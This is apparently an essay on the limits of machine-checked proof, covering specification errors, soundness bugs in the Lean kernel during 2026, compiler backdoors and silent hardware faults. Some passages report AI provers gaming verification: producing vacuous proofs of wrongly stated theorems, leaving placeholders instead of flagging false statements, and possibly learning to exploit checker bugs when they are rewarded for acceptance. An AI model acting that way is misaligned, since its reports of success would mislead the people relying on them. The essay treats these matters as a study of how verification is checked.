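De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that people would never trust proofs about programs as they trust theorems. On their account, mathematicians come to believe a published proof by reading it, putting it in their own terms and using it in their own work, and they find mistakes along the way. An 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. When an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology, they exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans. Nobody checks program verifications this way, they argued, because they are too long and dull to read, so people can only believe them "blindly, as a pure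 act of faith, or not at all".

Proof checkers answer half of this objection. They examine every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to read it to find out whether the steps follow. But when mathematicians retell and use a theorem, they also find out whether it is the theorem they wanted, and a proof checker can't do that. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) in the journal that published the article, a reader who had worked on statistical software for ten years agreed with the critics and could not recall a case in which a proof would have been useful. The letter makes a related distinction between mistakes in the program and mistakes in the specification. A proof that the program meets its specification can rule out only the first kind.

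The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues were right to reject program verification but had given the wrong reasons. He argued in *Program verification* (1988) that the idea confuses algorithms with executable programs. An algorithm is an abstract structure, so deduction can establish truths about it, as it can in geometry. An executable program is part of a physical system, and people can learn how such a system behaves only through experience, which always leaves some uncertainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

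The article caused an uproar. One letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of a gross misunderstanding and denied that the purpose of verification was to give an absolute guarantee. Barwise describes some calmer replies. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that verification could extend down to individual logic gates, where the difference between the mathematical function and the physical device is too small to matter. If even that difference ruled out verification, they said, physical science would be impossible too. They described their goal as highly accurate prediction. Dobson and Randell said that supporters of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program works with the reasons for believing that it works.

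Barwise agreed with Fetzer that proofs of correctness are about mathematical models. He called treating a model as the thing it represents the "Fallacy of Identification", and he thought people in the field sometimes did this. But every application of mathematics to the world has the same gap between the model and the thing. Engineers have better models of computers than scientists have of most things, because people built computers and know how they work.

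Fetzer's argument rules out certainty, because a credence of exactly 1 that the robot will follow a legal route would require a credence of 1 that its hardware works. His more careful opponents wanted only near-certainty, which the argument allows. The argument also concerns only the last step of the chain, and the program that returns an empty list would be useless even on perfect hardware.

### A published list of assumptions

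seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. Its developers have proved that its C code meets a specification, and their page *What the Proofs Assume* lists everything they assumed without proof.

Some of the assumptions are about code. The kernel for ARM processors contains about 340 lines of hand-written assembly language for tasks such as entering and leaving the kernel, and the proof assumes that they are correct. The proof also assumes that the kernel is already loaded and running, so it doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The developers review these parts by hand.

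Other assumptions are about hardware. The proof assumes that the processor behaves as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it is running within its operating conditions. It also assumes that no other device writes directly to memory in a way that interferes with the kernel. If the robot ran on seL4 and its camera stored pictures directly in memory, a faulty camera driver could overwrite the kernel, so the engineers would have to verify that driver too.

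Two of the assumptions are more unusual. The first is that the developers have identified every condition needed for memory to behave as their model assumes while the kernel runs. The proof checker can confirm that the kernel meets the conditions they identified, but it can't confirm that they thought of all of them. The second, which the developers know to be false, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could travel. Their proof that secrets do not leak relies on this assumption, but the model omits timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but it applies only to the channels in the model.

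The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that the proof checker was right to accept this proof, but they think the other assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble. They no longer have to trust the compiler on some processors, because automatic tools check its output against the C code. More work could remove other assumptions. For example, the developers had already proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct. But proof cannot remove the assumption that a cosmic ray will not change the memory.

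A list like this helps an agent interpret bad news. If the robot learns that its processor is overheating, it knows that the processor is outside its operating conditions and that the proof no longer applies. If it learns that the compiler has a bug, it can check whether the tools check the compiler's output for its processor.

### Testing software that has a proof

Two studies looked for bugs in verified software, and both found them almost entirely in the parts that the proofs did not cover.

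Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which. They could do this without knowing the right answer in advance, provided each program had only one correct meaning. That was difficult to ensure because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and 52 more partly open. Csmith had to avoid them all or make sure that they did not affect the output.

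Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. (They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, so their majority votes were not undermined by a shared fault.)

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six bugs in an unverified part at the front of CompCert that made it silently produce wrong code. In one case, a function that should have returned 1 returned 0. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the target processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction had room only for a 16-bit number, whose minimum is −32,768. The description left out this limit because its writers expected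 the assembler, which runs after CompCert, to catch numbers that didn't fit, and it caught this one.

CompCert's developers then extended the verified part, partly because of these reports. Yang and colleagues tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code, which was true of no other compiler they tested. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, where most of the optimization happens, but they found none there in CompCert. In 2019, Lipton's blog reported this result in *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, forty years after he and his co-authors had predicted that verification was bound to fail.

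*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers must keep their copies of the same data consistent even when messages are lost or machines crash. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing tests, and disrupting the network and the file system.

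| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server deletes its old backup before the new one is safely on disk |
| Specification | 2 | A client's test for consistency can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success when the prover has crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, the rules that keep the copies consistent, are the hardest part to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are much larger and have many more users. But the result fits their explanation of why verification works, which is that a verified part can break its specification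 only if the programmers make a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it.

The connecting code had no such protection. Verdi's programmers assumed that one read from the network would always return a complete request, and the server crashed when a read returned half of one. Another crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use, and the function used too much memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

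One of the specification bugs resembles the sorting example. Clients of a system like IronFleet sometimes send a request twice in case the first copy was lost. The server should carry it out only once, and IronFleet's did. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, the program still passed verification, because the specification did not require the protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Whether the omission was a bug depends on what users expected, which a proof cannot establish.

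The tool bug in the table was more alarming because it made IronFleet's build tool report that every program had passed verification, even programs containing plainly false statements. The prover had crashed because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries, and the build tool stopped reading the output before reaching the crash message.

Three research prototypes and one compiler are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in operating systems, hardware and the core of the provers. Within those limits, the evidence suggests that proofs greatly reduce errors in the parts they cover. The remaining errors tend to occur where verified code meets everything else, so the robot's engineers should look closely at the code that passes routes from the planner to the motors.

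### False and empty statements in mathematics

Mathematicians now face the same problem when they formalize theorems in proof assistants such as Lean, where AI systems often write both the statements and the proofs. The theorem's statement serves as the specification. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement is the intended one.

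Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to measure AI provers. Their automatic checks covered 13 versions of these sets, about 10,000 problems, and produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the computer could certify a fault, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement. Many versions overlap, so these figures are not error rates. Half of the certified faults came from a single set, ProverBench, whose files assumed some claims without proof, so a prover could cite them instead of proving them.

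Many faults come from the difference between Lean's arithmetic and the ordinary kind. Lean's natural numbers do not go below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. In one problem, the theorem says that the set of numbers *a*² + 1 is strictly inside the set of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The first set starts 2, 5, 10. In ordinary arithmetic, the second formula gives 2, 1, 2 and 5 for *b* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the second set contains everything in the first and also the number 1. But in Lean, *b*² − 4*b* is 0 for those four values, so the formula gives 5 each time. The theorem is then false because the second set does not contain 2.

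Other statements are true only because their assumptions can never hold. One problem was about a repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is *N*. The formal version included the assumption that no number smaller than *N* is a period, but did not exclude 0. Shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period and the assumption is impossible to satisfy. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, just as any claim is true of the members of an empty list.

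False statements lower a prover's score and weak ones raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems with certified faults, and the provers solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two.

A sound checker will at least never accept a proof of a false statement. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a library of about 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory, which the researchers built with an AI agent. Three false statements survived several rounds of the agent's own review. One of them used a rectangle to put an upper limit on the area under a curve, which fails if the curve rises above the rectangle. The agent could not prove any of the three, but it never concluded that they were false. It kept leaving placeholders where the proofs should be and suggested larger and larger changes to the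 rest of the work. The human researchers showed that the statements were false by constructing counterexamples.

When a statement is true but empty, its proof succeeds, so there is no failure to warn of the problem. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) reports an example. Coquand asked the AI system Claude to prove a version of Gödel's theorem in the proof assistant Agda. Roughly, the theorem is that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Claude found a very short proof that turned out to be trivial.

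The proof needed a function that lists the formulas the theory can prove. The specification required every provable formula to be on the list, but it did not require every formula on the list to be provable. A function that lists all formulas, including "0 = 1", therefore meets it. The theorem then says that if the theory proves "0 = 1 is not on the list", it also proves 0 = 1. This is easy to show for such a function:

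1. "0 = 1" is on the list, and the theory can confirm this by calculation.
2. If the theory also proved that "0 = 1" is not on the list, it would contradict itself.
3. A theory that contradicts itself can prove anything, including 0 = 1.

As Coquand points out, the final statement had the correct form. But one of its terms had the wrong meaning, so a reviewer who read only the last line would have approved it. This fault is unrelated to Gödel's discovery. In the corrected version, the function lists the harmless formula "0 = 0" whenever its input does not represent a valid proof. The complete proof takes about 50,000 lines.

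The same question arises for famous results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents running one of its models had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalizing the proof and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, note that independent reviewers, who were still at work that month, also have to check that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. Checking the proof in Lean also doesn't show whether a newspaper headline refers to the version with an outside force or the one without, and Gusev and Bernal Neira add that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the one without.

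### How far anyone can check a specification

De Millo and colleagues began their article with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser: if someone replaces a vague intuition with a precise definition, how can they show that the two are the same? They can't prove it, because an intuition is not a formal object, but they can look for differences in several ways.

The simplest way to find faults in a specification is to have people read it. This is practical because specifications are usually shorter than the programs they describe, but Coquand's example shows that readers must also examine the definitions. AI systems can help people decide what to read first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems and asked about six kinds of fault in each. It caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that about 15% of the cases had a fault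 and that GPT-5.2 also flagged about half of the sound ones. A warning therefore raised the probability of a fault from 15% to 24%, and no warning lowered it to about 3%. The researchers chose problems with known faults, so the 15% figure would be different elsewhere. GPT-5.2 was much better at spotting missing conditions and wrong definitions than mistranslations.

Agents that work alone may not look for such faults. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the histories of nine human projects in Lean and asked three AI models to take the next step at each point. Of the definitions the models changed, between 59% and 92% contained a placeholder for a missing proof, compared with 19% for the humans. The models also tended to avoid definitions with unusual statements. The study did not test whether the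 models could find a wrong statement, but it suggests that somebody has to ask them to look for one.

A second method is to search for counterexamples. Trying a few small cases would have exposed the false theorem about the two sets of numbers, and a computer can also search for assumptions that contradict each other. These searches work well for finding statements that are false or vacuous, but they do not reveal that a true statement is too weak.

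Engineers can find weak specifications by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. If the robot's engineers made the sorting program return an empty list and the proof still went through, they would know the specification was incomplete. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. For three functions in IronFleet, it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a change that disabled protection against repeated requests but still passed verification. The method shows what a specification allows, but a person still has to decide whether that matters.

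Engineers can also prove things about the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that the counter could reach any value after a single request to add one. Nobody would want such a counter, so the specification had to be too weak. A similar proof by the seL4 developers had a better outcome, showing that their kernel enforces security properties such as protecting one program's data from another. But each of these proofs compares one formal statement with another, and people still have to judge the highest-level statement themselves.

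How hard a statement is to prove can also be a sign that it was formalized wrongly. Zhang, Lee and Liu recommend that when an agent repeatedly fails to prove a statement, people recheck the statement before trying another proof. A surprisingly easy proof is also a reason to recheck it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems with a trivial proof. Nobody had noticed until then that the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had in mind.

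Finally, engineers can test the finished system. A test run exercises the code, compiler and machine together on a single input, whereas a proof covers every input but only part of that system. Fonseca and colleagues designed tests for the assumptions that the proofs relied on, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

The robot can do some of this checking itself. Before it sets off, a short program can compare the planned route with the map, square by square. This would catch a route through a blocked square whether the cause was the compiler, the connecting code or a hot processor. But it would miss a person standing in the aisle, because it uses the same definition of "blocked" as the proof.

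## Errors in proof checkers and in hardware

None of the robot's engineers read the proof that its planner keeps to unblocked squares. They ran it through a proof checker, which accepted it. If the checker has a bug, or a hardware error occurred during the check, the proof may be invalid, however good the specification is.

### Why one small program does the checking

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) divide the work between separate programs. Large programs, which increasingly use AI models, search for the proof and fill in details that the user left out. They pass the result to a smaller program called the kernel, which checks each step regardless of where the proof came from. A bug in the large programs may produce a bad proof, but a working kernel will reject it. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel,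 which is small enough for experts to read closely.

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a design that goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner. In this design, a theorem is a protected type of data that only the kernel's functions can create. The proof assistants Isabelle and HOL Light use this design. Lean instead stores each complete proof as data, which uses more memory but lets a separate program check the proof again.

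In either design, a single soundness bug can affect every result the checker accepts. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one contradiction can also accept a proof that the robot's planner is correct and another that it isn't.

### The layers under the checker

A kernel can fail because its logic is inconsistent or because its programmers made a mistake. Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, considers programming mistakes a much greater worry, because logicians have studied the main systems of logic thoroughly. The mistake could also be in a layer beneath the kernel, such as the compiler and its helper programs, the operating system, the firmware or the processor. Carneiro observes that the case for trusting these layers is largely social. People trust the compiler, for example, because it has compiled many programs and they have fixed the bugs they noticed.

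In principle, engineers could prove a checker correct all the way down to the logic gates or even the manufacturing process. But such a proof would apply only to computers with one chip design, and most manufacturers keep their designs secret. Carneiro therefore aimed for a proof about the checker's machine instructions, which would hold on any processor that follows the published specification of a common processor family.

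Even a small kernel is vulnerable if it shares a process with other code. In a language such as C++, certain errors anywhere in a program can corrupt memory used by another part of it. Carneiro's remedy is to run the checker as a separate program, so that the operating system keeps other code out of its memory.

Compiled Lean programs also depend on a *runtime*, a body of C++ code that manages memory. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. The agents had proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, for files under a gigabyte. The tester removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors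 in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime. When a program requested an enormous array, the runtime's calculation of the size wrapped round to a small number, so it reserved far too little memory. Every version of Lean up to that point had the bug.

A proof can also depend on the compiler. Lean lets users establish the result of a calculation by compiling and running it, which is faster than having the kernel work through it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a function for extracting part of a string that behaved differently when compiled. If the starting position was extremely large, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole original string. This implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and the researchers used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.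 The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms included an entry for the compiled calculation, which would have warned a careful reader.

A verified proof checker can still print the wrong verdict. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents built verified checkers for the output of solvers, which are programs that work out whether a set of constraints can be satisfied. While testing one checker, Philipp found that a version with the exits for "accepted" and "rejected" swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The original proof covered the checker's decision but not what the program did with it, so Philipp extended the proof to cover both. The project also uncovered soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including the widely used solver z3.

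### The soundness bugs of 2026

In 2026, AI models became good enough at examining code to find soundness bugs in the major proof assistants. Researchers working with AI found seven in Rocq. A series of bugs in Lean followed.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed an error in its proof checker that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The error let a malicious program make the kernel, which checks proofs, accept any statement as a theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. It did not affect comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

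The next bug came to light through the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust.

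The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it depended on two unrelated bugs. In some definitions of data types that refer to other data types, Lean's kernel dropped certain arguments without checking that they made sense. Nanoda did check those arguments, but the old version failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The disproof took an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and put it where Lean's kernel never checked. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before anyone reported Lean's, so the current version would have rejected the disproof.

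On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned users that the bug could get past comparator and urged them to update nanoda as well.

Two unrelated bugs would rarely affect the same proof by accident. But an AI system that keeps searching until both checkers accept its work may find a combination of bugs that nobody would hit by chance. The nanoda bug had become public shortly before. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Another developer, Joachim Breitner, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available around then.

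Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (August 2026) separates the soundness bugs from purely precautionary fixes. Besides the Collatz bug, it lists one other soundness bug that could affect users of comparator who did not also run an external checker.

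In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Selsam had found using OpenAI's internal models. The table compares them with the Collatz bug.

| What was wrong in Lean | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel left some arguments in data-type definitions unchecked (the Collatz bug) | Nanoda did not share the bug, but an old version accepted the disproof because of a different one |
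| The kernel's answer about whether two expressions were equal could depend on what it had compared earlier | Nanoda rejected both false proofs that an AI agent built |
| The kernel treated a failure to classify an expression as a "no" instead of an error, and so skipped a safeguard | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Checkers that did not use Lean's runtime were safe |

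The September release also stopped supporting older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because their bugs could in rare cases make Lean's results unsound. GMP is not part of Lean, but the kernel relied on it whenever it worked with large numbers.

### What the bugs mean for trust in proofs

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who had attacked program verification with Alan Perlis in 1979, saw the bugs as confirmation of their view. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that machine-checked proof has not ended the regress of doubt, because a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. They quote a promise on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". They also fear that a hidden flaw in a shared library could affect everything that depends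 on it, especially as AI systems add proofs that no one will read.

They are right that no kernel can guarantee absolute correctness, and Lean's own release notes record several ways in which its kernel fell short. Their account of the Collatz case is less accurate. They attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots", but the two checkers failed because of different mistakes in different places. That description fits one of the September bugs better, because nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean's kernel.

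Lean's developers emphasise their repairs and the value of checking proofs more than once. They fixed the bugs quickly, but speed doesn't help with a bug that nobody has reported. It is more reassuring that ordinary Lean code would not have triggered any of the three September bugs, which all needed input built on purpose. A mathematician who makes honest mistakes is therefore unlikely to have proved a false theorem through them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. An AI system may learn to exploit the checker's bugs without intending to deceive anyone, if its developers reward it whenever the checker accepts a proof.

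The bugs of 2026 give the robot's engineers little reason to doubt the planner's proof if they wrote it themselves. If an AI agent wrote it and nobody read it, they should at least run it through current versions of several checkers.

Paulson, who helped to create Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers are worth the effort. Writing two days after the Collatz report, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He thinks soundness bugs come from putting too much in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and Paulson attributes several of Rocq's past soundness bugs to its kernel's rules for recursive functions. Isabelle derives such things from a few simple axioms, and does so outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. The derivations are laborious. Isabelle has had soundness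 bugs too, though Paulson says far fewer than some other systems.

Nanoda's results from the following days weaken Paulson's objection to independent checkers. It caught every bug that Selsam found in that first search. However, these were tests by people looking for bugs, not cases in which nanoda exposed a false theorem that somebody believed.

Paulson's argument for simpler kernels still stands, and simplicity also makes independent checkers easier to write. Metamath, a system with very simple rules, had 17 known checkers in almost as many programming languages by 2019, according to Carneiro. How the checkers were written matters more than how many there are. The Collatz bug also affected lean4lean, another checker for Lean, because its programmer had copied the faulty part of the design from the official kernel. Philipp's project used separate agents, data structures and verification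 tools for the two checkers in each pair, but the agents that wrote the second checker could read the theory behind the first, so any mistake in that theory could have reached both.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that checks a proof with all four and with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. Two of the new kernels use the same checking method, which an AI system proved consistent, but one is written in Lean and the other in Rust. Running both is meant to guard against bugs in the compiler or runtime, since the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' tools. It would not protect against a mistake in the shared method.

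### A compiler that hides its own changes

Someone could also tamper with a compiler on purpose. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the password program's source code will find nothing wrong with it. They might still find the change in the compiler's source code, so the attacker adds a second change that makes the compiler insert both changes into any compiler it compiles.

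The attacker compiles this version, installs it and restores the original source code, so all the source code is clean, including the compiler's. But when people use the installed compiler to build the next one, it inserts the changes again. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, can't protect anyone from a program they have no other reason to trust.

The same trick would work against a proof checker. An altered compiler could recognise the checker's source code and make the compiled version accept one false theorem. A proof about the source code would still be valid, but it would not describe the program that ran. DeMillo and Lipton use Thompson's argument to show that the regress never ends.

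David A. Wheeler developed *diverse double-compiling*, a practical test for this kind of tampering, and described it most fully in his 2009 dissertation. The test uses a second compiler that somebody else built. The installed compiler, *A*, may contain a hidden change, and is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code with itself.

1. Compile *A*'s source code with the second compiler. The result will contain different machine instructions from *A*, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should behave as *A*'s source code describes.
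2. Use that result to compile *A*'s source code again.
3. Compare the outcome with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is a faithful translation of its source code, the two files should be identical, because programs that behave alike produce the same output from the same input. If *A* contains a hidden change, the second compiler will not have added it in step 1, so the output of step 2 will lack it and the files will differ. This works only if compilation is repeatable. If a compiler adds the current time to its output, for instance, the files will differ even when *A* is faithful to its source.

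Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that somebody had deliberately corrupted. The second compiler only has to compile *A*'s source code correctly and be free of the same hidden change, so it can be untrustworthy or poor in other respects. An attacker would therefore have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways, which gets harder as the number of possible second compilers grows.

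A match in Wheeler's test shows that the machine instructions correspond to the source code, but the source code may still be wrong. A correctly compiled copy of the Lean kernel with the Collatz bug in it would have passed. The test also assumes that the computer carries out the instructions correctly.

### Processors that get the answer wrong

Computers store many of their bits as electric charges, and a particle of radiation can change one without damaging the chip. Some of these particles come from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging, and others from cosmic rays that strike the atmosphere. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, an electronic voting system gave one candidate 4,096 votes too many. Officials noticed because the total was higher than the election rules allowed. Since 4,096 is 2¹², a single changed bit would explain the error. Investigators found no fault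 in the software and suspected a random bit flip, though nobody could prove it.

Memory errors are common across large groups of computers. In *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber found that about 8% of the memory modules in Google's servers had at least one correctable error in a year. Many of these errors came from lasting defects in the modules rather than from radiation.

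A random bit flip is unlikely to make a proof checker accept a false theorem. The proof would have to be wrong already, and the flip would have to hide the mistake instead of crashing the checker or making it reject the proof. The engineers can also run the checker again on another computer. Carneiro says that a faster checker leaves less time for a cosmic ray to strike, but he considers the risk usually negligible. The robot's planner is more exposed, because it calculates a new route for every trip on the same processor, and the robot sets off straight away.

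A mistake in a chip's design affects every copy. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed errors in his calculations with prime numbers and traced them to Intel's Pentium processor. When the Pentium divided, it looked up part of each answer in a table, and five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that only about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, but replacing the chips cost it $475 million. Repeating the calculation on another Pentium would not have exposed the error, because the other chip had the same table.

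Individual chips can also have defects. When a processor gives a wrong answer without any error message, engineers call it *silent data corruption*. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Dixit and colleagues at Meta, describes how files went missing from a database. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size, and on one machine it sometimes got 0 for files that were not empty, so it skipped them. The engineers traced the fault to a single core, one of the processor's many separate calculating units. That core correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵² as 142, but it gave 0 for 1.1⁵³ instead of 156. Meta eventually found hundreds of processors with similar faults.

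Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported similar faults in *Cores that don't count* (2021). They found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Some failed only at certain temperatures, voltages or speeds, and some became faulty with age. One core made encryption errors that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. A program that tested its work by encrypting and decrypting a message on that core would have found nothing wrong. The robot could miss an error in the same way if its planner and the program that checks its routes shared a faulty core.

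A larger study at Alibaba, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), covered more than a million processors and found that about 3.6 in every 10,000 caused silent errors. Some of these errors appeared only under particular conditions, such as high temperatures, so the robot's processor could pass every test while cool and still miscalculate when it overheats on a long trip.

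Training a large AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks on one calculation, so even rare faults matter. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. It attributes six of them to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any undetected cases. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025) gives a rate of roughly one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices, far higher than the rate of errors from cosmic radiation.

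*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), by Ma, Pei and colleagues, examined what such faults do to a model. The researchers compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of silent errors. They made the calculations repeatable, so that any difference had to come from the hardware. In most cases, the errors changed individual calculations only slightly, and such small differences would be hard to notice without a healthy machine for comparison. Even so, training on a faulty machine could end with different values for the model's internal settings, and some errors caused sudden jumps in the measure of how badly the model was doing.

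### Extra bits and extra processors

Engineers protect stored data by adding redundant bits. The simplest protection is a *parity bit*, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. Suppose the robot stores the number of bottles in a crate, 11, which is 1011 in binary. There are three 1s in 1011, so the parity bit is 1. If any one of the five bits flips, the total becomes odd and the robot detects an error. It can't identify which bit flipped, so it can't repair the number. If two bits flip, the total stays even and the robot misses the error.

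*Error-correcting memory* uses several overlapping parity checks to locate the error. In a scheme that Richard Hamming devised around 1950, the robot spreads its four data bits over seven positions and uses the other three for checks:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

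The check bit in position 1 makes the number of 1s even across positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The check bit in position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one in position 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. Suppose radiation flips the bit in position 6. The check for position 1 still passes, because it doesn't include position 6, but the checks for positions 2 and 4 fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error, so the memory flips that bit back.

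This scheme fails when two bits flip. If the bits in positions 3 and 6 both change, the failed checks are 1 and 4, which point to position 5. The memory then changes the bit in position 5, which was right, all three checks pass, and the robot reads 0101, or 5 bottles instead of 11. Adding one more parity bit over all seven positions prevents this. When two bits flip, the overall total stays even although some of the other checks fail, so the memory can report an error it cannot repair. Error-correcting memory in servers commonly works this way, with 8 extra bits for every 64 bits of data. Three or more flips can still produce wrong data without an error being reported.

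A robot can also keep three full copies and take a majority vote on each bit. The table compares the methods for a four-bit number.

| Method | Extra bits | One flipped bit | Two flipped bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity bit | 1 | Detects it | Misses them |
| Hamming's scheme | 3 | Corrects it | "Corrects" the wrong bit |
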